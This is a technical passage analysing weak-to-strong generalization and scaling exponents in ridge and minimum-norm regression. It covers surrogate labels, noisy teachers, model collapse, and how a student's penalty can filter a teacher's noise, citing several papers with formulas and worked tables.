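The proof about random students does not cover the setting of the result about exponents. Ildiz and colleagues proved that a student's actual error is close to the formula when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the feature variances stay between two positive constants, and the target's coefficients have a bounded norm. None of these conditions holds for the scaling law, where the number of features goes to infinity and their variances go to zero. Even with 500 features and α = 2, the largest variance is 250,000 times the smallest. In the main example, the squared coefficients grow as i^(1/2), so their norm is unbounded.

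Accuracy is another difficulty. Their theorem bounds the probability that the error and the formula differ by more than ε, but the bound is useful only if ε is larger than roughly p^(−1/4). With p proportional to n, the permitted discrepancy shrinks as about n^(−1/4) while the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so for large n the discrepancy could be larger than the error. To study exponents, the researchers therefore switched to the infinite-feature version of the formula, as others had done before, and proved their scaling law for that formula.

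Later work on ridge regression suggests that the gap is technical. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, fixed an infinite-dimensional feature distribution and varied only n. For certain power-law-like spectra, they showed that the bias and variance match their predicted values up to a factor that tends to 1, which is accurate enough to determine exponents. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, extended the approach to any target function with finite energy, including rough targets such as r = 1/8, whose coefficients have infinite norm. A surrogate changes only the vector that generates the labels, so similar methods would probably work for it too.

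A second claim by Ildiz and colleagues has a more serious problem. They state that training on surrogate labels is equivalent to *covariate shift*, in which the labels are true but the training and test inputs have different distributions. If the two were equivalent, the negative result about exponents would also hold under covariate shift, for which *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error of interpolating models.

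A minimum-norm interpolating student learns different models from surrogate labels on the original inputs and from true labels on suitably rescaled inputs, even though the labels are identical. If the surrogate doubles a coefficient, for example, its label is the same as the true label on an input with that feature doubled. The models differ because minimum-norm interpolation is sensitive to the scale of its inputs.

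In the bounds of Mallinar and colleagues, each feature's contribution to the noise error is proportional to the ratio of its test variance to its training variance. Making the training inputs ten times as large as the test inputs therefore reduces the error from a given amount of label noise by a factor of 100. No surrogate can produce this reduction, because the student's noise term does not depend on the surrogate.

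The conclusion about exponents also fails when the designer can choose the training inputs, at least for smooth targets. If the inputs vary only in the first n/2 directions, n examples with clean true labels determine the coefficients in those directions exactly. The remaining error comes from the later directions and is of order n^(−(β−1)). When β is above 2α+1, this falls faster than n^(−2α), the best rate achievable with any labels on the original inputs. At α = 2 and β = 9, the exponent rises from 4 to 8.

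### With a ridge penalty, the bound no longer holds

The constant-factor bound requires Ω to stay away from zero. This always holds for an interpolating student, because the number of directions it learns is proportional to n. A ridge student can learn far fewer, in which case its Ω can go to zero. Wu and colleagues describe the result of Ildiz and colleagues as the only earlier one connecting weak-to-strong generalization with scaling laws, and they name regularization as one of the things that change that result.

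In an appendix, Ildiz and colleagues extend the best surrogate and the best mask to ridge students. The formulas stay the same, except that τ now solves the equation that includes the penalty ρ. This is right as long as Ω remains the sum of (1−ζ_i)² divided by n. However, their statement that the true coefficients are the best surrogate when features have equal variance holds only without a penalty. In the earlier example with 400 equal features and 100 clean labels, adding a penalty of ρ = 350 makes the student shrink coefficients to an eighth of their size. Ω is then 1/16, and the best surrogate multiplies every coefficient by 1.875, which lowers the error from 0.82 to 0.77 of the target's energy. The surrogate partly undoes an excessive penalty, and removing the penalty would lower the error further, to 0.75.

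The appendix does not work out any exponents, but they follow from the same formula. Let the student learn m = n^z directions, with z below 1. Then Ω is of order m/n, and for small Ω the ratio of the best error to the true-label error in direction i is about

Ω / ((1−ζ_i)² + Ω·ζ_i²).

This goes to zero in every direction of which the student learns a fixed share, however small. Only in directions where the learned share 1−ζ_i is below about √Ω does the surrogate make no real difference. The learned share falls as (m/i)^α beyond direction m, so good labels extend the student's effective reach from m directions to about

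m·(n/m)^(1/(2α)).

Without noise, the error exponent rises from 2α·min(r,1)·z to

min(r,1)·(2αz + 1 − z).

When r is above 1, almost all the error is in the first few directions, where the ratio is about Ω, so the surrogate multiplies the error by n^(z−1), which adds 1−z to the exponent. At α = 2 with a constant penalty ρ = 1, z is 1/2 and the exponent rises from 2 to 2.5. The exponent also rises for rough targets, from 0.25 to about 0.31 at r = 1/8.

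These gains are measured against a student with a badly chosen penalty. An interpolating student trained on clean, true labels gets exponents of 4 and 0.5 in the same two cases, with no designer. If the labels are clean and the student's penalty can be tuned, even the best surrogate cannot improve the exponent, because no student can exceed 2α·min(r,1) with any labels.

Constant label noise changes this, and then even a well-tuned student can benefit. Suppose that true labels and pseudo-labels carry the same noise variance σ². The surrogate leaves the noise term, about σ²·m/n, unchanged, but it lowers the rest of the error, so the student can afford a stronger penalty. Balancing the two parts gives a best exponent of

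2αr/(1 + (2α−1)·r), for r up to 1,

compared with 2αr/(1+2αr) for tuned ridge regression on true labels. In the running example, with α = 2, r = 1/2 and a noise variance of 1, the formulas give:

| Labels | Penalty ρ | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | n^(1/3) | 0.012 | 0.00013 | 2/3 |
| Best surrogate | n^(3/5) | 0.0052 | 0.000023 | 4/5 |

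The mechanism resembles pre-emphasis in FM radio, where the transmitter boosts the high frequencies before broadcasting and the receiver turns them back down, along with the hiss picked up on the way. The surrogate likewise exaggerates the weaker directions, and the student's penalty shrinks them back along with the noise. At a million labels, the largest multiplier in the table's second row is about 145, in a direction that the student would otherwise barely learn. This does not work for an interpolating student, because its penalty-free fit shrinks the middle directions too little and passes too much of the leftover on to other features. Its best multiplier therefore never exceeds 1.21 at α = 2.

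An exponent of 4/5 can be better than the minimax exponent of 2/3 for this class of targets because the minimax rate applies to learning from noisy true labels, whereas the surrogate starts from the true coefficients. A designer who knew those coefficients could use them to predict directly and would not need a student.

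## What an interpolating student inherits from a trained teacher

A trained teacher estimates the true coefficients from n_t noisy labels, so its pseudo-labels contain its estimation errors. In the simplest case, teacher and student are both minimum-norm interpolators on the same p features, and the student is trained on the teacher's predictions for n_s fresh inputs. Ildiz and colleagues also analyze a surrogate (the teacher) trained on data, and they allow its inputs to have a different distribution from the student's. Zeinalpour and Najafi change only the data between the two stages and ask when the student outperforms its teacher.

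### The student is a projection of its teacher

Suppose the teacher's coefficients are (3, 1) and the student sees a single input with features (2, 1). The pseudo-label is 7, and the minimum-norm fit is (2.8, 1.4), which is the closest point to (3, 1) on the line through (2, 1). A second input in any other direction would let the student recover (3, 1) exactly. In general,

student's coefficients = P·(teacher's coefficients),

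where P is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the n_s inputs span. Once n_s reaches p, that space contains everything and the student is a copy of its teacher. Below p, the student keeps part of the teacher and loses the rest.

Zeinalpour and Najafi proved that P, on average, keeps a larger share of directions with higher variance, and that these shares add up to n_s. It keeps only part of each direction. For large samples, the share kept in direction i is 1−ζ_i, which is the share the student learns.

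Losing part of the teacher helps only if the lost part is mostly error. When all features have equal variance, P keeps a fraction n_s/p of both the signal and the error, and the student's error is a weighted average of the teacher's error, with weight n_s/p, and the error of always predicting zero. The student therefore improves on the teacher only if the teacher is so noisy that predicting zero would be better. Because of this exception, Zeinalpour and Najafi's claim that improvement is impossible in this case without a ridge penalty is slightly too strong. The interesting cases, in which the student can improve on a useful teacher, have unequal variances.

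### How much of the teacher's noise gets through

The teacher's error has a part that comes from missing some of the target and a part that comes from fitting noise. The noise part is

V = σ²·Ω_t/(1−Ω_t),

where Ω_t is the teacher's overfitting factor (γ_T in Zeinalpour and Najafi's notation). With constant label noise, V does not shrink as n_t grows, so for large n_t it is nearly all of the teacher's error.

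The student treats this noise as it would treat any wrong coefficients in a surrogate. In direction i, it multiplies the energy of the teacher's noise by

(1−ζ_i)² + (Ω_s/(1−Ω_s))·ζ_i².

The left-hand term is noise that the student copies, and the other term comes from noise that it can't learn but still has to fit. In directions the student learns fully, ζ_i is 0 and the multiplier is 1. In directions it can't learn at all, ζ_i is 1 and the multiplier is Ω_s/(1−Ω_s), which for an interpolating student on a power-law spectrum is α−1.

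This explains Zeinalpour and Najafi's limiting result. The teacher's noise is spread over roughly n_t directions. If n_s is large but still far below n_t, almost all of that noise lies beyond what the student can learn, so to the student it looks like random label noise of variance V, which leaves an error of (α−1)·V. The gain over the teacher is therefore

V − (α−1)·V = (2−α)·σ²·Ω_t/(1−Ω_t),

which is the formula they derive. At α = 1.5 the student halves the teacher's error. At α = 2 it changes nothing to leading order, and at α = 3 it would double the error.

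The result for α = 2 is a bit misleading, because the student does better with more pseudo-labels than this limit allows. When p is far above n_t, averaging the multiplier over the teacher's noise gives these ratios of student error to teacher error:

| α | n_s far below n_t | n_s = n_t | n_s far above n_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
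| 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |

The middle column is 7/6 − 5/(6α). At α = 2, the ratio for any n_s is 1 − 2q/(1+q)³, where q = n_s/n_t. The best choice is therefore half as many pseudo-labels as true labels, which removes 30% of the error. With ten times as many pseudo-labels as true labels, the student removes only 1.5%.

All of these are constant factors. The multiplier is smallest at ζ_i = 1−Ω_s, where it equals Ω_s, and for large n_s, Ω_s is at least (α−1)/α. An interpolating student therefore keeps at least that fraction of its teacher's noise for any choice of large n_s. If σ² is constant, neither error falls as n_t grows. If σ² shrinks as n_t grows, the noise parts of both errors shrink at the same rate.

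### How many pseudo-labels the student needs

The student also misses some of the target that its teacher had learned, and with few pseudo-labels this can outweigh the reduction in noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated the tradeoff for Gaussian inputs, a target whose coefficients are random with equal variance, and a number of features p that exceeds n_t and grows in proportion to it.

Their cleanest result assumes that n_s also grows in proportion to p. If α is at most 2 and there is any label noise, then in the limit the student beats the teacher for every n_s below p. If α is between 2 and 1+√2 ≈ 2.41, the student beats the teacher above a critical ratio n_s/p and does worse below it. This ratio depends on α and p/n_t but not on the amount of noise, because the missed signal vanishes in this limit and only the filtering of noise is left. For steeper spectra, the student still does worse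 than the teacher when n_s/p is small, but whether it ever does better can depend on p/n_t, and they settle only some of these cases.

"Every n_s below p" has to be read with the limit in mind, since it excludes small fixed numbers of pseudo-labels. In their simulations with p = 400, n_t = 200, α = 1.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, the student was worse than the teacher until it had about 17 pseudo-labels. For α below 2 and small noise, they locate this threshold at

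n_s ≈ (c/((2−α)·V))^(1/(α−1)),

where c is the constant in τ ≈ c·n^(−α). This is where the signal lost, about c·n_s^(−(α−1)), equals the gain (2−α)·V. At α = 1.5, with p far above n_t, the threshold is about 230 pseudo-labels for a noise variance of 1 and about 23,000 for a variance of 0.1. A less noisy teacher leaves less to filter out, so the student needs more data before filtering pays. With no label noise at all, the student never wins.

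For α above 2, the results are less regular. At α = 2.2 and a noise variance of 0.5, the formula gives a critical number of about 34 pseudo-labels out of a possible 400, and the simulated student overtook its teacher at about 38. With the noise variance raised to 2, the student beat its teacher with one or two pseudo-labels, did worse than it with about 3 to 29, and beat it again with more. With very little noise and α between 2 and 2.5, no fixed number of pseudo-labels is enough, so n_s has to grow with p.

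The evidence for these regimes isn't equally strong. Existing theorems on deterministic equivalents cover n_s proportional to p. For fixed n_s, and for n_s that grows more slowly than p, Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the same formula still holds. That includes the limiting gain (2−α)·V. The simulations agree reasonably well with the formula at small n_s, but they are all at p = 400. (The researchers also study a random-feature student, for which a limited width can filter the teacher's errors in a similar way.)

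### A fixed teacher and more pseudo-labels

What happens to the student's scaling exponent if the teacher stays the same and only n_s grows? For α = 2 and their random targets, which correspond to r = 1/4, the sums have a simple form when p is far above n_t and both samples are large. The teacher's error is π²/(4·n_t) + σ², and the student's is

(π²/(4·n_t))·(1 + 1/(q(1+q)²)) + σ²·(1 − 2q/(1+q)³), with q = n_s/n_t.

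With as many pseudo-labels as true labels, the student has 25% more error than the teacher from missing the target and 25% less from noise. Its total error is therefore lower when noise causes more than half of the teacher's error.

As q grows, both brackets tend to 1 and the student's error tends to the teacher's. In the table, the teacher is trained on 10,000 true labels with a noise variance of 0.0001, which gives it an error of 3.5·10^(−4). The exponent in each row is the slope between the previous row and that one.

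| n_s | Error on pseudo-labels | Exponent | Error on clean true labels | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24·10^(−4) | | 25·10^(−4) | |
| 10,000 | 3.8·10^(−4) | 0.79 | 2.5·10^(−4) | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3.5·10^(−4) | 0.05 | 0.25·10^(−4) | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5·10^(−4) | 0.00 | 0.025·10^(−4) | 1 |

The student's error follows a power law at first, but the curve bends near n_s = n_t and then goes flat. Someone who measured it only up to a few thousand pseudo-labels would see just the power law and might extrapolate it. A ridge penalty can prevent the plateau that noisy true labels cause, but no penalty can keep the error falling as n_s grows when the teacher is fixed.

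In the top row of the table, pseudo-labels are slightly better than clean true labels for training the student. If the teacher also trained on clean labels, this happens whenever n_s is below about 0.62·n_t, and the advantage peaks at 11% near n_s = 0.26·n_t. The teacher has already shrunk the late directions, which helps the student for the same reason that the mask of Ildiz and colleagues does. So an ordinary trained model can do some of what the ideal surrogate does. However, this teacher needed more true labels than the student had pseudo-labels, and it predicts better than the student.

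### Model collapse as the same plateau

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models. The regression version is very close to the problem above. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) studies a chain of k models, each fitted by least squares to n_t labels from the model before it, with fresh noise of variance σ² each time. A final student then learns from n_s labels from the last model in the chain, with noise of variance σ_s². A single teacher is the case k = 1.

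If every model has more examples than features and the student uses no penalty, the student's error is about

σ_s²·p/(n_s−p) + k·σ²·p/(n_t−p).

Only the left-hand term depends on n_s. In the simulations with 300 features, n_t = 600 and σ² = 0.04, the plateau is 0.04 for each generation in the chain.

With fewer examples than features, the chain becomes a sequence of projections. If the features have equal variance and each model is trained on fresh inputs, every generation keeps a fraction n_t/p of the signal's energy, even when the labels are noiseless. At n_t = p/2, about 3% remains after five generations. If all the models reuse the same inputs, only the first projection removes any of the signal.

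For power-law spectra and a ridge student that learns m directions, their modified scaling law amounts to

m^(−2α·min(r,1)) + σ_s²·m/n_s + k·σ²·m/n_t, for n_s above p,

ignoring constants. The last term is new. The chain's models have noise of about k·σ²/n_t in each direction, and the student picks it up in the m directions it learns. Below n_s ≈ p, this noise acts like ordinary label noise and its contribution falls with n_s. Their teacher's n_t is a fixed multiple of p, so the crossover comes when the student has about as many labels as the teacher had. If the final labels carry no fresh noise, the best error beyond that point is

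(n_t/k)^(−g), with g = 2α·min(r,1)/(1+2α·min(r,1)).

This rate does not depend on n_s. If the same student were trained on clean true labels, it would achieve a rate of n_s^(−2α·min(r,1)). The exponent g in n_t is the usual one for tuned ridge regression on noisy labels, and a ridge student can reach it even though this teacher is trained without a penalty.

This works only if the penalty suits the teacher's data. With the usual penalty for n_s noisy true labels, m grows with n_s, so the student copies more of the teacher's noise and its error can rise as data are added. Dohmatob and colleagues observed this rise with simulated data and with kernel regression on MNIST digits, and they describe the error as diverging. For a fixed number of generations, "diverging" is an overstatement, because m cannot exceed p and the rise must stop around the unpenalized plateau.

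A companion paper finds a similar law in a different kind of model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, consider a learner that simply memorizes the answer to every item it has seen, where item i turns up with probability proportional to i^(−b). A generator trained on n_t examples has seen only about the n_t^(1/b) most common items. A student trained on n_s of its outputs then has an error of about

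n_s^(−(1−1/b)) + n_t^(−(1−1/b)),

so it again stops improving near n_s = n_t. After k generations, the right-hand term is k times as large.

This model can also produce a worse exponent instead of a plateau. If the generator makes rare items rarer, with frequencies falling as i^(−b′) for b′ above b, the student's exponent drops from (b−1)/b to (b−1)/b′. For b = 1.5 and b′ = 2, it drops from 1/3 to 1/4. The paper states the result for b′ below b, but its formula would then give a faster rate. The exponent changes because the generator supplies the inputs as well as the answers. Weak-to-strong training uses genuine inputs, so this mechanism doesn't apply there.

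### Adding some true labels

In the memorizing model, a small share of real data restores the original exponent. If a fraction π of the examples is real, the plateau ends at around n_t/π total examples, and the error then falls as if only the real examples counted. When Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on text generated by earlier versions of itself, mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the deterioration.

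Synthetic data does more harm in regression. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyzes mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) summarizes that paper's finding as an error floor that remains unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. According to the literature review in *Context Collapse* (2026), the same analysis shows that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can halt progress.

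However, the error floor can be very low. With a fixed number of features, the same input distribution and a synthetic share s, least squares converges to (1−s) times the true coefficients plus s times the teacher's, which leaves an error of s² times the teacher's error. At a share of 0.1%, this is one millionth of the teacher's error, so the student stops improving only when its error is too small to matter in most applications. Mixing has different effects in the two models because a memorizing generator omits rare items but makes no errors on common ones, while a regression teacher is slightly wrong everywhere and the student averages in those errors.

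Later work has mostly looked for mixtures that avoid collapse over many rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) shows that fresh real data in every round can prevent collapse in linear models with more features than examples. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) distinguishes these repeated rounds from a fixed, finite distillation procedure on fresh inputs. The latter is closer to weak-to-strong training, which has one teacher and one student, so errors do not compound over generations.

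## How a ridge student can improve on a noisy teacher's exponent

An interpolating student keeps at least a fixed fraction of its teacher's noise, however much data there is. A ridge penalty lets the student learn far fewer directions than its teacher did, so the fraction of noise it keeps can shrink to zero. Wu and colleagues derived how fast this fraction shrinks and found that the student's scaling exponent can be better than its teacher's. In the extreme case, the teacher's error plateaus while the error of a student trained on its predictions falls at the minimax rate.

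### Two ridge regressions in a row

The teacher and student are both random-feature ridge regressions, each with its own draw of features. The noise in the teacher's true labels has constant variance σ², and the student trains on fresh inputs.

Both draws come from the same distribution, so the teacher and student share the same feature directions and power-law variances. They can differ only in width, penalty and number of examples. In several of the cases below they differ only in the penalty, so the student is not "stronger" in the everyday sense.

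Let n_t^(z_t) and n_t^(z_s) be the numbers of directions that the teacher and the student effectively learn. Up to constants, the student's number is the smallest of

(n_s/ρ_s)^(1/α), n_s and p_s,

and the teacher's follows the same rule with its own penalty, sample size and width. Both numbers are powers of n_t, so z_s can exceed 1 when the student has more pseudo-labels than the teacher had true labels.

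Both models below are very wide unless otherwise noted, so the teacher's error has the exponents derived earlier for ridge regression. Missed signal contributes n_t^(−2α·min(r,1)·z_t) to the teacher's error, and noise contributes σ²·n_t^(z_t−1). The student cannot recover signal that the teacher missed, so its own missed signal is of order n_t^(−2α·min(r,1)·m), where m is the smaller of z_t and z_s.

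### Where the teacher's noise goes

The teacher's noise is about σ²/n_t in each of the n_t^(z_t) directions it learns. A student that learns just the top n_t^(z_s) directions copies only the noise in those, which totals about σ²·n_t^(z_s−1).

The rest of the noise is still in the pseudo-labels. The student cannot learn it, so it acts like random label noise with a variance of about σ²·n_t^(z_t−1), which is nearly all of the teacher's noise. The student passes on a share of it equal to its overfitting factor, which is of order n_t^(z_s)/n_s. For z_s below z_t, the student's noise is therefore of order

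σ²·( n_t^(z_s−1) + n_t^(z_t−1) · n_t^(z_s)/n_s ).

In the running example, with α = 2, r = 1/2 and a noise variance of 1, suppose the teacher trains on 1,000 true labels with a penalty of 1/1,000, and the student trains on 1,000 pseudo-labels with a penalty of 10. The teacher learns about 490 directions and the student about 10. According to the deterministic equivalent, the teacher's error is 0.62 and the student's is 0.021. Of the student's error, 0.012 is noise copied from the teacher, 0.004 comes from partly fitting noise that the student could not learn, and 0.005 is missed signal. Using more pseudo-labels and raising the penalty in proportion would remove the 0.004 but not the 0.012.

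This teacher's error would still be about 0.62 after a million labels, but the student can learn from its predictions. They equal the true values plus errors that lie mostly in hundreds of directions where the target has almost no energy. The predictions therefore serve as ordinary noisy labels for the student, slightly cleaner than the raw ones.

The exponents confirm this interpretation. While n_s is well below n_t, a tuned student of this teacher has an error of order n_s^(−2/3), the same order as if it had trained on n_s noisy true labels. Once n_s reaches about n_t, the noise copied from the teacher dominates the error, which levels off at order n_t^(−2/3).

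### When the exponent improves

According to Wu and colleagues, the student can improve on the teacher's exponent only if the teacher learns more directions than the student (z_t > z_s). Otherwise the student inherits noise of the same order as the teacher's and misses at least as much signal.

They then show that this is enough of an opening whenever noise dominates the teacher's error. For a wide teacher, noise dominates when

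z_t > 1/(1+2α·min(r,1)),

meaning that the penalty is too weak and the teacher has learned more directions than its labels can support. The student has a better exponent if

(1−z_t)/(2α·min(r,1)) < z_s < z_t,

provided it also has many more pseudo-labels than learned directions. Below the lower limit, the student misses so much of the target that the missing signal outweighs the teacher's noise. A teacher dominated by noise always leaves some room between the two limits, so there is always a penalty that works. The best choice is z_s = 1/(1+2α·min(r,1)), the same number of directions that a well-tuned teacher would have learned. With enough pseudo-labels, this gives the student the minimax exponent for r up to 1.

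The table shows the running example with n_s = n_t and a student penalty of n_t^(1/3), so z_s = 1/3. The errors come from the deterministic equivalent with a noise variance of 1, for a thousand and a million true labels.

| Teacher's penalty | z_t | Teacher's exponent | Student's exponent | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n_t^(−1) | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.62, then 0.62 | 0.021, then 0.00022 |
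| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.025, then 0.00079 | 0.013, then 0.00013 |
| n_t^(1/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.012, then 0.00013 | 0.016, then 0.00017 |
| n_t^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.020, then 0.00052 | 0.027, then 0.00061 |

The student's exponent is 2/3 in each of the upper three rows, even though the teachers range from very poor to well tuned. The constants differ, though. The student's error is about 1.7 times as large with the worst of these teachers as with a well-tuned one, while a teacher with a penalty of 1 hardly increases it.

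With the penalty n_t^(1/3), the teacher is already well tuned, and the student raises the error by about 30% because it shrinks the signal a second time. A student with a much weaker penalty would just copy this teacher.

The teacher with the penalty n_t^(1/2) also has a suboptimal exponent, but for the opposite reason. Its penalty is too strong, so it has learned only about 6 directions from a thousand labels and 32 from a million. No student can improve its exponent of 1/2, because the missing directions are not in the pseudo-labels. So a bad exponent is not enough to make a teacher improvable. With wide models, the student can correct overfitting but not underfitting. (A teacher that is too narrow is a separate case, in which a wider student can sometimes improve the exponent even with clean labels.)

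### Setting the student's penalty

The student's penalty does not need precise tuning to improve on the teacher's exponent. In the running example with n_s = n_t, if the teacher's penalty is 1, any student penalty that grows with n_t but more slowly than n_t^(1/2) improves the exponent. If the teacher's penalty is n_t^(−1), the range of student penalties that work runs from n_t^(−1) to n_t, excluding both ends.

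But the best penalty depends on n_t as well as n_s. To learn the right number of directions, the student needs

ρ_s ≈ n_s / n_t^(α/(1+2αr)), for r up to 1,

which is n_s/n_t^(2/3) in the running example. The penalty has to rise in proportion to the number of pseudo-labels, because more pseudo-labels from the same teacher contain no new information about the target.

The usual rule for noisy true labels would instead set ρ_s = n_s^(1/3). Suppose a teacher with 1,000 true labels and a penalty of 1/1,000 labels a million inputs. The usual rule gives a penalty of 100, so the student learns about 100 directions and its error is about 0.12. A penalty of 10,000 limits the student to 10 directions and reduces the error to 0.017. If n_s grows as n_t², the usual rule lowers the exponent from 2/3 to 1/3. The same mistake raised the error in the model-collapse experiments of Dohmatob and colleagues.

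Holding out some of the pseudo-labels is not a good way to choose the penalty because, when pseudo-labels are plentiful, the student that best predicts the held-out ones is nearly a copy of the teacher, noise included. Choosing the penalty well requires either some true labels or knowledge of α and r, and either of these could have been used to tune the teacher. The result is most useful when the teacher already exists and nobody can retrain it. If the original n_t labels are still available, fitting a well-tuned ridge model to them gives the same exponent and, in the example above, an error of 0.012 instead of 0.021.

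Limiting the student's width can have the same effect as the penalty. With a very large number of pseudo-labels and a fixed penalty, the student learns about as many directions as it has random features, and its overfitting factor p_s/n_s is tiny. Wu and colleagues point out that the student must then be narrower than its teacher to filter out noise. In the running example, this can mean about ten random features for a thousand true labels. The term "weak-to-strong" fits this case badly, since the more accurate model is the smaller one.

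### How this fits with the ridgeless result

A wide interpolating student has an overfitting factor of order one, so the noise formula has a term as large as the teacher's entire noise, n_t^(z_t−1). Such a student can lower its teacher's noise by a constant factor but cannot make it fall faster as n_t grows. For the teacher with the penalty 1/n_t, an interpolating student with n_s = n_t has an error of about 0.49, compared with the teacher's 0.62, whether n_t is a thousand or a million. This is why Zeinalpour and Najafi found only constant-factor gains for large n_s.

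Wu and colleagues derive both noise terms in their proof, but their theorem on the student's scaling law includes only the copied noise, with an exponent of 1 − min(z_s, z_t). This exponent is correct when n_s is at least of order n_t^(z_t), but too optimistic with fewer pseudo-labels. It leads them to say that a wide student with almost no penalty can improve on its teacher's exponent if n_s is small enough.

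In the running example with a teacher penalty of 1, suppose the student interpolates n_t^0.4 pseudo-labels. The shorter formula gives the student an exponent of 0.6, better than the teacher's 0.5. Including the term it omits gives 0.5, the same as the teacher's. This agrees with the earlier result that an interpolating student with relatively few pseudo-labels keeps α−1 times its teacher's noise, which is all of the noise when α = 2.

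The next table gives the student's exponent for different kinds of labels, covering the comparisons behind the two main theorems. Throughout, n_s = n_t and the teacher's penalty is 1, so the teacher's exponent is 1/2. "Noisy" means that the noise variance is constant.

| Labels for the student | Wide interpolating student | Ridge student, ρ_s = n_t^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's predictions | 1/2 | 2/3 |
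| Noisy true labels | 0 | 2/3 |
| Clean true labels | 2 | 2/3 |
| Clean labels from the best surrogate | 2 | 1 |

Ildiz and colleagues compare the two 2s in the interpolating column, while Wu and colleagues compare the ridge student's exponent of 2/3 with the teacher's own 1/2.

If Wu and colleagues had used the other comparison, they too would have found no gain. Their ridge student has the exponent 2/3 on the teacher's predictions and also on the same number of noisy true labels. The pseudo-labels are as good as true ones for the exponent, but no better. (The 1 in the ridge column reflects a penalty that is far too strong for clean labels, which the surrogate partly undoes.)

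In the interpolating column, replacing noisy true labels with the teacher's predictions raises the exponent from 0 to 1/2. This does not contradict the claim that better labels cannot improve an interpolating student's exponent, because that claim assumes label noise that fades as the sample grows. Here the true labels have constant noise, while the pseudo-labels have no fresh noise because the teacher has already averaged most of it away. The interpolating student benefits from the teacher's regularization, but it only matches the teacher's exponent, which the teacher reached using n_t true labels.

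If the true labels are noisy, either the teacher or the student has to be regularized. The student can copy a regularized teacher, or it can be regularized itself and learn from a teacher that overfits. The student improves on the teacher's exponent only when the teacher's regularization was too weak and the student's is stronger.

### What Wu and colleagues simulated

Wu and colleagues tested the exponents on simulated Gaussian features with 20,000 directions and power-law variances, averaging over 25 runs. They varied n_t in three situations and compared the measured errors with the deterministic equivalent and the predicted power laws.

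- The teacher's noise dominated and its error did not fall with n_t. A properly tuned student reached the minimax rate.
- The true labels were clean, and the teacher's error came from missed signal. Two of three students had a better exponent than the teacher.
- The teacher had the best penalty and reached the minimax rate. None of the students improved on it.

The measurements agreed closely with the theory in all three cases. These simulations follow the theory's assumptions exactly, so they test the mathematics and the size of finite-sample effects, but not whether real problems behave this way.

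Other experiments used less convenient data. One used Gaussian inputs, tanh features and a *single-index* target, meaning one that depends on the input only through a single projection, to which it applied the error function, an S-shaped curve. Another used MNIST digits as inputs and error-function features. Wu and colleagues estimated the feature variances and the target's coefficients from a large dataset, put them into the formula, and compared the predicted student errors with the average of 10 runs. The predictions matched well as width, penalty and sample size changed.

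These checks are useful because they support the formula for the student's error on two datasets that don't satisfy the proof's assumptions. But they provide little evidence about whether a student can improve on its teacher's exponent. The teacher and student had equal widths and sample sizes, and the teacher's penalty was always half the student's. When the ratio of the penalties is fixed, both models learn the same number of directions up to a constant factor, so the theory predicts no improvement in the exponent.

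### What they proved

The student's power laws hold for the deterministic equivalent. A separate theorem bounds how far an actual student's error can be from that equivalent. Its proof first holds the teacher's coefficients fixed and averages over the student's randomness, then averages over the teacher's randomness.

Wu and colleagues bound the discrepancy between the student's actual and predicted error only in absolute terms, whereas Defilippis and colleagues have a relative bound for a single ridge regression. Under favorable conditions the discrepancy is at most about n^(−1/2), where n is the smallest of the two sample sizes and two widths. In the running example the predicted error falls as n_t^(−2/3), which is faster than n_t^(−1/2), so for large n_t the theorem allows a discrepancy much larger than the predicted error, and the bound is weaker still when the models are narrow.

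The theorem establishes the exponent when the error falls slowly enough. Wu and colleagues note that the case of r close to 0 and α close to 1 includes teachers whose error does not fall at all and students that reach the minimax rate. But the minimax rate is very slow in this case. At α = 1.1 and r = 0.05, its exponent is about 0.1, so halving the error takes roughly a thousand times as many true labels.

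They conjecture that a relative bound also holds for the student, for a broad class of spectra and targets. This is harder to prove than for a single regression because two sources of randomness interact and add cross-terms to the student's error. The conjecture is plausible because the measured errors in the simulations kept following the formula even where the absolute bound allows larger deviations. Until someone proves it, the 2/3 in the running example is proven only for the deterministic equivalent, and remains a well-supported prediction for actual students.

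### Noise filtering without a change of exponent

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds the same asymmetry between weak and strong penalties in a simpler model. Moniri and Hassani give all features equal variance and use ridge regression for both teacher and student. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its optimum, no student outperforms the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is below its optimum, a student with more pseudo-labels than features outperforms the teacher whenever its own penalty is small enough. A student with fewer pseudo-labels than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

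Suppose the teacher fits plain least squares to twice as many noisy labels as features, and the noise variance and the target's energy both equal 1. The teacher's error is then 1. A ridge student with unlimited pseudo-labels can halve all the teacher's coefficients. This reduces the error from noise to 0.25 and adds 0.25 from bias, for a total of 0.5. A teacher with the best ridge penalty would have an error of 0.41.

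Moniri and Hassani let the number of features grow in proportion to both sample sizes, so the errors approach constants and the result does not involve an exponent. In the example above, the errors would be 1, 0.5 and 0.41 at any scale. With equal variances, the student's penalty also shrinks every direction by the same factor. The student therefore cannot drop the directions that contain mostly noise, which is its best way to improve on the teacher.

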